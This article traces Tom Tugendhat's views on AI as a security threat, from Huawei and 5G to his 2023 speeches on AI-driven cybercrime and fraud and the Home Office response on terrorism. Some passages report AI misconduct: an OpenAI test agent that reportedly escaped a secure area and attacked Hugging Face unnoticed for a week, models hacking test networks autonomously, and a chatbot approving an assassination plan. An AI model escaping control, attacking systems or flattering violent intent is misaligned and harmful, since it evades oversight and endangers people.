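# Tom Tugendhat on artificial intelligence as a threat to national security

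## From the army to the Home Office: his career and his early views on Chinese technology, to 2022

Tom Tugendhat is a British Conservative politician who was the UK's Security Minister from September 2022 to July 2024. The Security Minister works in the Home Office and is responsible for counter-terrorism, organised crime, fraud, cybercrime and state threats (hostile acts by foreign governments short of war, such as espionage, sabotage and political interference). Tugendhat's views on artificial intelligence (AI) matter mainly because of when he held the post. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than three months after he took office. A year later, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, an intergovernmental meeting on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Between those two events, AI became a subject on which a minister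 for crime and terrorism had to have a position. Tugendhat is still the MP for Tonbridge in Kent, and UK Parliament's *Tom Tugendhat* page now lists him as shadow Foreign Secretary, the opposition's spokesman on foreign affairs.

He worked in intelligence before entering politics. According to his official biography on the government's website, *The Rt Hon Tom Tugendhat MBE VR MP*, he began his military career in the Territorial Army, the part-time reserve, which mobilised him for the Iraq War in 2003 as an Arabic-speaking intelligence officer with the Royal Marines. In 2005 the Foreign Office asked him to go to Afghanistan to establish a National Security Council, and he also helped set up the government of Helmand Province. He then served two more years with the Marines, ending with a last patrol in July 2009. He later became military assistant and principal adviser to the Chief of the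 Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces.

Tugendhat still draws on Afghanistan in his arguments about technology. In a June 2025 article on drones, republished on his website in *Articles, podcasts, and radio*, he recalled that each NATO soldier there cost nearly a million dollars to maintain, while the insurgents killing them cost tens of thousands, a ratio of about 50 to 1. For Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airbases, he compared a £250 million bomber with a £500 drone and got a ratio of 500,000 to 1. That is too high even on his own numbers (117 drones for eleven aircraft gives something under 50,000 to 1), but the gap is still far wider than in Afghanistan. He counted AI and cyber capabilities among the tools that only superpowers once had and that determined groups with modest budgets can now get.

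Tugendhat entered Parliament on 7 May 2015 as MP for Tonbridge and Malling. From 2017 he chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of the Foreign Office and can question ministers and publish reports, but cannot make policy. He held the chair until Liz Truss became Prime Minister and made him Security Minister on 6 September 2022. A May 2026 profile by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, *Tom Tugendhat*, describes him as an investor in start-ups since 2007 who advises companies in AI and digital security.

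### "Old men with tech"

Tugendhat's warnings about technology in these years were mostly about China. He had at first supported the government's friendly line towards Beijing, but took offence in 2018 when Chinese officials tried to dictate which members of his committee could visit. He still called a deeper partnership desirable when he presented the committee's report on China to MPs in April 2019, in a debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2019). But he saw "hard limits to what co-operation can achieve", and said that without a proper strategy the UK risked putting economic considerations ahead of its values and its security.

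When an MP asked about the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, western China, Tugendhat replied that the Chinese security state was experimenting with its powers there, and that nobody yet knew "whether old men with tech can beat young people with ideas". He also told MPs that the committee had heard from academics about Chinese attempts to close down debate in British universities by using Chinese students as an economic lever. A university that relies on one country's students risks losing income if it offends that country's government, and Tugendhat soon made much the same argument about telephone masts.

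### Huawei and the 5G network

Huawei, a Chinese company, was one of the few firms able to supply equipment for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. British operators already used its equipment in their 4G networks, but the government was slow to decide whether to allow it in 5G. In July 2019 the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament complained in its *Statement on 5G suppliers* that the delay was seriously damaging Britain's international relationships. On 27 January 2020, the day before ministers were due to decide, Tugendhat used an urgent question to bring a minister to the House of Commons.

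Parallel Parliament's *5G Network and Huawei* (2020) records Tugendhat's warning that the decision on Huawei might "nest a dragon in our critical national infrastructure". He said that no later government could easily reverse it and that the country would live with it for 10, 15 or 20 years. He cited stories of Huawei's co-operation with the Chinese state in Uganda and Ethiopia, and of its links to the intelligence services and the police state in Xinjiang. He also advised MPs to "beware of strangers and the gifts they bear", arguing that if state subsidies allowed Huawei to undercut its competitors, as its accusers held, then its cheap equipment was a way of taking control of important networks.

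Elsewhere he was blunter about what China would gain. In City A.M.'s *UK 'must not let fox into the hen house' with Huawei decision*, he said the company was "integrally" part of the Chinese state, and the trade site Telecoms.com, in *UK MP lets rip on Huawei*, quoted his warning that the deal would leave Britain "hostage to a hostile state". These remarks combine two dangers. Whoever supplies and maintains the equipment may be able to read or disrupt what passes through it. Even without spying, a country that cannot do without a supplier has to think twice before it quarrels with the government behind that supplier. Huawei always denied that its equipment was used for espionage, but the denial answers the first worry better than the second, which concerns what Beijing might order in a future crisis.

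The government argued that it could manage the risk. Matt Warman, the junior minister who replied, insisted in his *2020 Statement on Huawei* that security would come first, and told MPs that the review of telecoms suppliers was not about one company or even one country. Press reports suggested that ministers would keep Huawei out of the "core" of the network, the central systems that route traffic and hold customers' data, but allow it in the outer parts, such as masts. Tugendhat answered this kind of reasoning by saying that you could guard every chicken individually, but it was better not to let the fox in. According to the copy of the debate in Street Guide's *5G Network and Huawei* (2020), another MP challenged the technical premise, quoting the view that "the distinction between core and edge collapses in 5G", so that a threat anywhere in the network is a threat everywhere.

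Cost was a harder objection. In the same debate the shadow Secretary of State cited an estimate by Mobile UK, the operators' trade body, that restricting Huawei could delay 5G by 18 to 24 months and cost the economy up to £6.8 billion. The operators had an interest in a high figure, since they would pay to replace the equipment, but Tugendhat offered no estimate of his own. He asked whether the risk was worth it, and answered by comparing a two-year delay with twenty years of dependence.

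Trade was also a concern, because China warned of "serious consequences" if Britain pulled out. Channel 4 News' *British companies or individuals in China could be targeted after Huawei decision* put this threat to Tugendhat and to Steve Tsang, a China scholar in London. Tugendhat had told the Commons that Britain must go on working with China on the environment, energy and technology, so he was not proposing to cut ties. The threat also somewhat helped his case, because China was already using trade as leverage by promising to punish Britain over its choice of telephone equipment.

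Ministers gave Huawei a limited role the next day. In March 2020, 38 Conservative MPs, including Tugendhat, rebelled against the plan, and in July the government promised to remove all the company's equipment from 5G networks by 2027. SPERI's *Why Sinoscepticism will remake British politics* places this reversal within a wider campaign by Conservative MPs. Also in July, the journalist Ailbhe Rea profiled Tugendhat in the *New Statesman* as the former soldier "changing Britain's China policy" (Rea 2020, *Tom Tugendhat*). He deserves part of the credit, but the immediate cause was American sanctions, announced in May 2020, that cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, judged that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk from whatever Huawei used instead.

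That October the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) supported Tugendhat's position, concluding that Huawei equipment had increased the risk from cyberattacks. Huawei called the report "opinion rather than fact". This criticism was partly fair because, as City A.M.'s *Huawei* noted, the committee relied on testimony from academics and security experts and produced no new evidence. Nobody in the public debate proved that Huawei had spied on Britain through its networks. Tugendhat's argument about dependence did not need such proof, but proof would have strengthened his remarks about the company's ties to the intelligence services.

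### The China Research Group and the sanctions of 2021

In April 2020, between the rebellion and the reversal, Tugendhat and a fellow Conservative MP, Neil O'Brien, founded the China Research Group. It looked at Chinese industrial and foreign policy, and at what it called "technology futures", meaning who develops, owns and regulates the platforms on which later growth depends. Tugendhat told the BBC that the group would not be "anti-China", and its founders said that it would not campaign. But its model was the European Research Group, the Conservative faction that had made Theresa May's premiership so difficult over Brexit. The New World's *Questions over Commons committee chair's involvement with Tories' new China Research Group* asked whether Tugendhat could properly lead the group while chairing a cross-party committee on foreign affairs. The question is reasonable and matters when reading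 the committee's later reports on China, although MPs of several parties put their names to those.

In March 2021, after Britain had imposed sanctions over abuses in Xinjiang, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced sanctions on nine British people and four organisations for spreading "lies and disinformation". Tugendhat headed the list, which also included the China Research Group. According to the barrister Maya Lester (2021) in *China sanctions 9 British nationals & 4 entities*, the measures froze any assets in China, forbade Chinese citizens and institutions to do business with those named, and barred them and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. The German broadcaster DW reported Tugendhat's response, in which he wrote that "the contrast is clear" between Britain sanctioning people who violated the rights of Chinese citizens and China sanctioning those who defended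 them.

### Takeovers and technical standards

A foreign state can also gain technology by buying the company that has it. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, took over Newport Wafer Fab, a semiconductor plant in south Wales. Tugendhat said in ITV News' *MPs call for urgent review into Chinese takeover of Welsh microchip factory* (2021) that Britain's fiercest competitors, China above all, had often used investments abroad "to gain access to important technologies and information". His committee wanted the government to assess the sale under the National Security and Investment Act, a new law that lets ministers block or undo deals on security grounds. The MPs wrote that failing to do so would show an "unrealistically optimistic" view of Chinese intentions.

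Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, asked his National Security Adviser to look at the deal, but little seemed to happen. City A.M.'s *MPs question why promised security review into sale of UK semiconductor giant* covered the committee's second report, published in April 2022, which asked why ministers had still not used their powers. That November, when Tugendhat was already in government, ministers used them to order Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the plant. The case was about whether Britain would use its new law at all, rather than about AI. Newport made fairly simple chips, for cars among other things, and had no part in supplying the processors that train AI models.

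Tugendhat's last big statement on technology as chair came two months before his appointment, with the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Encoding values* (2022). The report covered the technical standards that decide how systems handle data and privacy, which the committee believed Russia and China were trying to rewrite. The MPs called the government's response "incoherent and muted". Tugendhat's own statement described data as "the most powerful new currency" and said that the largest technology companies had more geopolitical influence than many states, so Britain had to negotiate with them as well as with governments. He added that the same technology could also be used for good, a point he would repeat as a minister when he spoke about AI.

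### What a Security Minister controls

The new job gave him power over only some of these issues. The Home Office is responsible for policing, crime and terrorism, and its Security Minister works under the Home Secretary. Tugendhat could propose new criminal offences, set priorities for the police and the National Crime Agency, and press companies to do more about fraud. He also chaired the Defending Democracy Taskforce, a cross-government group that works to counter foreign interference.

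Since February 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not the Home Office, has led on AI policy, including any rules for the companies that build AI models and the government's work on testing those models. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which answers to the Foreign Secretary. The business department, and later the Cabinet Office, held the power to block takeovers. As minister, Tugendhat spoke about AI-assisted fraud, which his own department had to deal with, and about the dangers of advanced AI in general, where other ministers controlled the policy.

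### The AI terms he would use

A large language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers. Generative AI is the wider category of systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though researchers disagree about how to test for it.

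Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit human values and intentions. It is different from preventing misuse, though the two are easy to confuse. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a convincing fake email from a bank, the danger comes from his intentions, and catching him is a job for the police. Alignment deals with systems that pursue aims neither their developers nor their users wanted, which may happen without anyone committing a crime.

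## The 2023 speeches on AI: cyberattacks, fraud and superintelligent computers

Tugendhat gave his fullest account of AI in Belfast, at CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual cybersecurity conference. The government published the text on 20 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. He returned to the subject that autumn, briefly at a security industry trade event on 26 September, and then at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. The RUSI speech appeared on 31 October, the day before the AI Safety Summit opened. He talked about machines cleverer than people only in the Belfast speech.

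### Belfast: cheaper attacks and "coding weapons"

Most of Tugendhat's *Security Minister CYBERUK speech* was about ordinary cybercrime. A new survey had found that 11 per cent of businesses had been victims of cybercrime in the past year, at a cost of about £15,000 each. He said ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had become a service that criminals without technical skills could buy. He called this "a democratisation of crime" and expected AI to take it further.

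Tugendhat reasoned that cyberattacks depend on finding a weakness, and that AI would automate the search. Skilled people are expensive and slow, so a program that can do their work makes attacks cheaper and puts them within reach of people who previously lacked the skill. Defenders can run the same search and repair what they find, if they look first and have the staff to make the repairs. Tugendhat gave other examples of defensive uses of AI, such as spotting malicious Russian activity in huge volumes of data in Ukraine, and possibly combating child grooming. He also warned about deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered sound, images or video that pass for a real person.

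The passages on graver dangers are short and rather vague. Tugendhat recalled the harm that a pathogen can do to the world, and said that Britain had to make sure it did not "see the same risk from AI". Speaking three years after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, he was presumably comparing the scale of the two dangers. He did not say that AI could help someone make a pathogen. He also said it was "not hard to see future AGI coding weapons". At a cybersecurity conference, this most likely meant AI that writes software for attacks, but it could also include designing physical weapons.

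Tugendhat said the models of the day were "not thinking yet" and mostly recognised and repeated patterns. But he said AGI was looking more possible. He gave no date for superintelligent computers that learned and developed on their own, but said they would change society more than almost any earlier advance.

### The argument against stopping AI

A month earlier the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not. City AM's *‘Genie won’t go back in the bottle’ on artificial intelligence*, a report of the Belfast speech, noted that Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others had signed. A common reply was that rivals would not comply, so whoever stopped would fall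 behind. Bill Gates told Reuters that he did not understand who could stop, or whether every country would agree to stop.

Tugendhat conceded that, given the stakes, anyone could understand the calls "to stop AI development altogether". But he held that nobody could enforce a halt, comparing it to trying to "write laws against maths". He said that Russia and China also wanted the technology, and quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He concluded that AGI was coming anyway, so Britain should put its effort into alignment instead of a "King Canute like attempt to stop the inevitable". He wanted "a national mission" to ensure that superintelligent computers made the world safer.

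The newspapers treated this as an answer to the open letter. City AM wrote that Tugendhat thought a pause was misguided, and the Jersey Evening Post's *‘Genie won’t go back in the bottle’ on AI, says security minister* also used "misguided" to describe calls to "suspend or stop" development. The speech contains neither "pause" nor "misguided". Tugendhat argued against stopping AI altogether, but the letter had not asked for that. A six-month break in the largest training runs of a few companies would be far easier to arrange than an end to all AI research.

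"Laws against maths" is the weakest part of the argument. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity, and governments can license, inspect or withhold all of these. Only a few companies can afford such training. No law can make people forget how to train a neural network, though, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the numbers that make it up. Strong encryption similarly spread abroad in the 1990s even though the United States treated it as a munition, but encryption runs on a home computer.

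The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China six months before the speech. Tugendhat had spent years asking British ministers to keep Huawei out of the 5G network and to review the sale of a Welsh chip plant, so he knew that a state could control hardware and companies. People evade such controls, which also get harder to apply as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. This makes a long halt difficult and expensive to enforce, but the phrase "laws against maths" suggests that enforcement is impossible.

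He also quoted Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, as saying that "technology happens because it is possible". Nuclear weapons are an awkward example for Tugendhat's case because, although they spread, treaties, inspections and controls on nuclear material have helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

The point about rivals is stronger. A halt in Britain alone would have achieved little, because most of the leading companies were American, and a Western halt might have given China the lead. But this is as much a reason to seek an agreement as to keep developing AI, and in April 2023 nobody had seriously tested whether China would accept one.

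Tugendhat called it essential that, by the time AGI arrived, "we are confident that it can be safely controlled". But he did not say what Britain should do in the hardest case, where AGI was close and nobody had that confidence. The obvious answer is delay, which he had just dismissed. The signatories of the open letter wanted a pause partly so that safety work could catch up. Tugendhat was also not in charge of the "national mission". Four days after the government published his speech, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, outside the Home Office.

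### The "finest clerks" remark

Tobias Ellwood, the Conservative chair of the Defence Committee, used another of Tugendhat's remarks to argue for regulation. In *AI is a Pandora's box*, a PoliticsHome article written after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, Ellwood reported Tugendhat's warning that AI was moving too fast for even the "finest clerks" in Parliament to regulate. Ellwood quoted only those two words, so the rest may be his paraphrase. He did not say when or where Tugendhat made the remark, and the phrase does not appear in any of the three speeches.

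Ellwood wanted AI regulated as President Eisenhower had wanted nuclear power regulated in 1953. He thought Britain had less than two years before AI became a security problem it could no longer control. Some of his evidence was poor, such as a story about an AI-controlled drone that "killed" its operator in a simulated test, which the US Air Force denied running.

The remark could support either side. If Parliament is slow, ministers might leave the detail to companies, or they might start early and give a regulator the power to update its rules. In October 2023 the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, used the same worry to argue for speed. He said in PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill* that the government had to act faster than it had on online safety, or the technology would have "moved on".

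### The autumn speeches

In September, Tugendhat's *Security Minister speech at International Security Expo* (2023) dealt mainly with terrorism, foreign interference and new laws. Near the end, he said that the coming summit would deal with the safety risks of frontier AI and "drive coordinated international action". He added that private companies had made many of the latest advances, so governments had to work with them directly to build in safety measures. The passage reads like a departmental brief, with phrases such as "safe and reliable development", and has little of the Belfast speech's style. It also fits badly with "laws against maths", because if a few companies are responsible for most of the progress, a government knows whom to regulate.

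In *Fraud and AI*, a later speech at RUSI, Tugendhat warned that AI could bring about "a new age of crime" if nobody checked it. His main example was FraudGPT, a chatbot for sale on the dark web. Its sellers claimed that it could write phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) in the style of the victim's bank, and suggest where to put the malicious links. The sellers are not a reliable source, but Tugendhat did present this as a claim. He worried more about scale and did not want to find that the Artful Dodger had "coded up into Al Capone", since one person with such a tool might run as many scams as an organised gang.

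He also said he had believed that nobody could fool him online until he saw a picture of Pope Francis in a fashionable puffer jacket and later learned that Midjourney, an AI image generator, had made it. If someone could fake a man that recognisable, he asked, "what about the rest of us?" He also gave a political example, a faked recording released before Slovakia's election.

He was fairly careful with the evidence. Fraud accounted for about 40 per cent of all estimated crime in the UK, he said, but "relatively few AI-powered scams have come to light so far". The 40 per cent figure covers all the fraud that AI could make worse, so it does not show how much AI had caused. He also said that reported fraud had fallen by 13 per cent over the previous year, and partly credited voluntary agreements with banks, telecoms companies and accountants.

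Tugendhat repeated the line about the genie and ended with three questions linked to the summit, which he left open. He asked how developers could build AI models "resilient to criminal intent", and how AI could help to find and remove harmful content quickly, given that most fraud starts online. He also asked what governments needed to do globally to balance progress and growth with safety and security. The first question is about misuse and leaves out alignment. The speech does use the word "misaligned", but to describe poor co-ordination between the organisations that fight fraud.

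### How far he treated AI as a catastrophic risk

In these speeches Tugendhat presented AI as a possible catastrophe only once, briefly, in Belfast. By October he was speaking almost entirely about crime. This does not show that he had changed his mind, because the RUSI event was about fraud, which was his department's responsibility. But his emphasis clearly differed from the Prime Minister's.

Sunak gave a speech on AI five days before the government published Tugendhat's. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records Labour's Matt Rodda quoting Sunak's warning that AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". Sunak also said that, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely, but told people not to lose sleep over it yet. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at the summit,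 referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Tugendhat did not use the word "catastrophic" in any of the three speeches.

The summit also gave some evidence on whether rivals would take part. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs on 9 November that China had attended and signed the declaration, although sceptics had expected it to stay away or refuse to sign. She called a separate agreement on government-led testing of models before release "truly a game changer". But the declaration did not oblige anyone to stop or limit anything, and the companies' commitments were voluntary. Rodda asked what would happen if a company no longer wanted to co-operate. Donelan accepted that the government would eventually have to legislate, but saw no need to rush.

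### Cyberattacks since the speeches

Tugendhat's forecast about cyberattacks has held up well. The best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, which the government set up under another name at the summit and which tests models on simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on its small, weakly defended company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which the institute published on 1 December, describes tests on a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time.

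According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. This is very close to the cheap, automated search for weaknesses that Tugendhat described in Belfast. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that users of the public version would meet. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC still took the result seriously and told organisations to reassess their resilience.

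Evidence from real attacks is less precise. On 26 November 2026 a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. Four days later Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. In the same answer he said that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted that Downing Street was more cautious, saying only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, told MPs that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI tools.

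Officials did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. They did not name a suspect or say which agency had made the assessment. The department had found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data, but it had not ruled this out. The attack's speed alone is fairly weak evidence that AI was involved, because hackers used automated tools long before chatbots. The attack is consistent with Tugendhat's warning but much less informative than the institute's tests.

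Shortly before the attack, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but stressed that these attacks did not exploit new kinds of weakness. Tugendhat had said in Belfast that most attacks were simple and that a few simple steps could prevent them. He had also praised the government's "phenomenal progress" in building resilience, which looks less convincing now. In January 2026 a later government admitted that Whitehall's approach to its own cybersecurity had failed over many years.

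In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. The agent had reportedly been out for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*. Tugendhat's Belfast remarks about safe control cover an incident like this, but his RUSI question about criminal intent does not, because no criminal was involved.

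### Fraud since the speeches

AI scams soon became more common. In early 2024, while Tugendhat was still minister, fraudsters used deepfakes of senior colleagues on a video call to persuade an employee of the British engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about £20 million. The Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 4.2 million incidents of fraud of all kinds in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, up 31 per cent on the year before and about 45 per cent of the crime in its headline measure.

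These figures are consistent with his warning but do not prove it. Victims rarely know what tools a fraudster used, so a survey of victims cannot separate AI scams from the rest. Fraud was also very common before ChatGPT. Good examples now support what he said about the realism of AI scams, but his claim that one person could do the work of a gang is harder to check from national totals.

### The 2026 campaign against superintelligence

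The argument about stopping AI returned to Parliament in 2026, this time only about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit its development, deployment and operation. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham in support. They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing". Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said the bill was not the right approach.

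ControlAI, the campaign group that published the letter, also campaigned more widely for superintelligence to be recognised as a threat to national and global security. More than 125 parliamentarians had backed that campaign by July. Stan named only a handful of the letter's signatories, and Tugendhat was not among them. Ahmed did not list the campaign's supporters. It is therefore unclear from their reports whether Tugendhat signed the letter or backed the campaign, and not doing so would not show that he disagreed.

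The campaigners could cite official warnings. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, which Westminster Brief covered, a peer quoted the AI Security Institute's view that unintended behaviour by AI could, at worst, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The letter's request for an international agreement as well as a British law also addressed the point about rivals. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading ControlAI's campaign, told Ahmed that Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". That is some way from the "front rank of AI powers", where Tugendhat had hoped to keep the country, although the American-owned Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, is based in London.

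Burnham's own language became stronger that autumn. On 30 November, Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reported his warning of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out his call for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. This is close to Tugendhat's position in Belfast, which was control without a halt, but it puts more emphasis on international agreement. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that Britain could lead on such guardrails through the G20, but would need the United States and China on board. Tugendhat had cited Russia's and China's ambitions as a reason not to attempt a halt, whereas Krasodomski treats China as a country Britain has to persuade.

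## Terrorism and child sexual abuse: the Home Office response to AI from 2023

In July 2023, three months after Tugendhat's Belfast speech, the Home Office added a warning about AI to CONTEST, the UK's counter-terrorism strategy. CONTEST dates from 2003 and has four strands: Prevent people from becoming terrorists, Pursue those who plan attacks, Protect likely targets, and Prepare to limit the harm when an attack happens. Suella Braverman, the Home Secretary, had the final say on the strategy, not Tugendhat.

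### The AI paragraph in CONTEST

The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism strategy (CONTEST) 2023* (2023) discusses technology in paragraphs 46 to 51, which cover live-streamed attacks, encrypted messages, cryptocurrency and tools that let amateurs do what once took an expert. Only paragraph 48 is about AI. There the Home Office judged that terrorists were "likely to exploit" AI to make and spread propaganda and instructions, and to plan and commit attacks. It also said that AI could greatly speed up the detection of threats.

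A Home Office unit wrote the strategy, not Tugendhat, and Braverman signed the foreword and presented it to Parliament. Tugendhat had spoken for the government in October 2022, when it announced the review that led to the strategy. His statement in *Review of government counter-terror strategy to tackle threats*, a month before the release of ChatGPT, did not mention AI. In paragraph 48 of the strategy, officials expected AI to make terrorism "more sophisticated with less effort", which resembles his Belfast argument about cybercrime.

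The strategy's figures on past attacks suggest that help from AI could matter most in bomb-making. Almost 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the UK since 2018 had involved knives or blunt weapons, which take little technical advice to use. Bombs are harder to make and much deadlier. Between 2005 and July 2023, six attacks with explosives killed 74 people, while twelve with only knives or blunt weapons killed nine. AI could therefore do more damage by helping even a few amateurs to build a working bomb than by helping many to plan a stabbing.

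### How terrorists have used AI

In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative that works with online platforms, said it had archived more than 5,000 AI-made items from terrorist and extremist channels, including propaganda posters from a media group aligned with al-Qaeda. One Islamic State supporter had used AI to transcribe an Arabic message and translate it into English and Indonesian. But Tech Against Terrorism found little sign of systematic use and called the activity experimental.

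Four months later, David Wells, a former GCHQ official, reviewed this evidence in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?* (Wells, 2024). He argued that AI mostly improved what terrorists could already do. He worried more about how they might get propaganda past the large platforms, which share digital fingerprints of known terrorist files so that each can remove copies. An altered file may no longer match its fingerprint. He thought people had overstated how much AI could help with planning attacks, partly because chatbots often made things up. He also cited a study of the British far right that found no serious interest in using AI and many complaints about "woke" chatbots.

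Wells was right to ask for a sense of proportion in early 2024, but his point that chatbots invent answers is weaker now because they have become much more accurate. Terrorists have also become more ambitious. According to CREST, a British security research centre, Islamic State supporters have used AI to produce news bulletins in several languages with human-like presenters.

There is less evidence on attacks. A submission published by the UK Parliament counted four terrorist or extremist attacks in the first half of 2025 in which AI had played some part. One was the New Orleans truck attack, which is a doubtful example. The FBI said the attacker had filmed the area beforehand with Meta's camera glasses, which is very different from using a chatbot to help plan an attack.

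In October 2026 LADbible's *MI5 Chief warns of growing terror AI threat* reported that Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, had warned that terrorists had tried to use AI to improve their "reconnaissance and attack methodologies". In late August, police in Montreal had arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, and alleged that he had used AI to plan it. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, a review by ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, opens with the case.

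Paragraph 48 was therefore right about propaganda, and its claim about planning now has some support. But nobody has shown how much difference AI made. A plotter gains little by asking a chatbot for something he could have found with a search engine.

### The demand for a chatbot offence

Opposition MPs thought the strategy had too little on AI. On 19 July 2023, the day after its publication, Labour's Holly Lynch brought Braverman to the Commons with an urgent question. Parallel Parliament's *Contest* (2023) records the exchange. Lynch said that Labour had called for a new offence of training chatbots to radicalise people, and asked what the government would do. Stuart McDonald of the Scottish National Party called the Windsor Castle crossbow attacker "a perfect example" of someone radicalised through AI, and asked whether the country needed new legislation.

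Braverman replied that AI had vast potential but carried risks that nobody yet fully understood. She was particularly worried about models like ChatGPT, because users could get round the safeguards fairly easily. She promised to work more with companies and allies, but did not say whether she would legislate.

Tugendhat gave a similar answer three months later. Trendall reported in *Terrorism* that Dan Jarvis, by then Labour's shadow security minister, had asked whether the Home Office would prohibit the promotion of chatbots that encouraged terrorist acts. In his reply of 24 October (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), Tugendhat referred Jarvis to the government's white paper on AI regulation and to the coming AI Safety Summit. He said the Home Office was talking to AI companies about radicalisation, and to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a government-appointed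 lawyer who examines how the terrorism laws work. He did not propose a new offence or rule one out. Civil servants usually draft such answers, so this one is better evidence of government policy than of his own views.

### The Windsor Castle case

On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A judge at the Central Criminal Court sentenced him to nine years for treason in October 2023, the same month as Tugendhat's answer. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Jonathan Hall (2025), who became Independent Reviewer in 2019, wrote that Chail had poor mental health and had been talking to a chatbot called Sarai. When Chail told it that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "That's very wise" and said he was very well trained.

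This is disturbing, but McDonald overstated it by calling it a "perfect example". In the exchange Hall quotes, Chail announces the plan and the chatbot approves. That is good evidence that the chatbot encouraged him, but not that it gave him the idea. Hall also described Sarai as a virtual girlfriend, and knew of no chatbot designed to radicalise people. Lynch's proposed offence of training a chatbot to radicalise people would probably not have applied to anyone in this case.

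When Hall wrote the report, he knew of no other case in the world in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack, but he could see why more might follow. Chatbots are patient, friendly and always available, and they tend to agree with the user, so a lonely person who already leans towards violence may have nobody to contradict him.

### Why the terrorism laws miss chatbots

In early 2024, Hall had called for new laws on radicalising chatbots. The Independent quoted him as writing that only human beings can commit terrorism offences, and that it is hard to find a person legally responsible for what a chatbot generates. That October, in a speech as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2024), he listed seven kinds of harm that terrorists might do with generative AI and said that chatbot radicalisation concerned him most. His 2025 report then compared each kind with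 existing law.

| Possible harm | Example | Hall's view of existing terrorism law |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda productivity | Quick translation into many languages | Covers users, but rarely the people who built the tool |
| Propaganda innovation | Deepfakes of dead attackers | The same |
| Chatbot radicalisation | A chatbot encourages its user to attack | Mostly does not apply |
| Attack facilitation | Advice on targets or weapons | Adequate |
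| Attack innovation | Help with biological agents or cyberattacks | Adequate for people who plan attacks |
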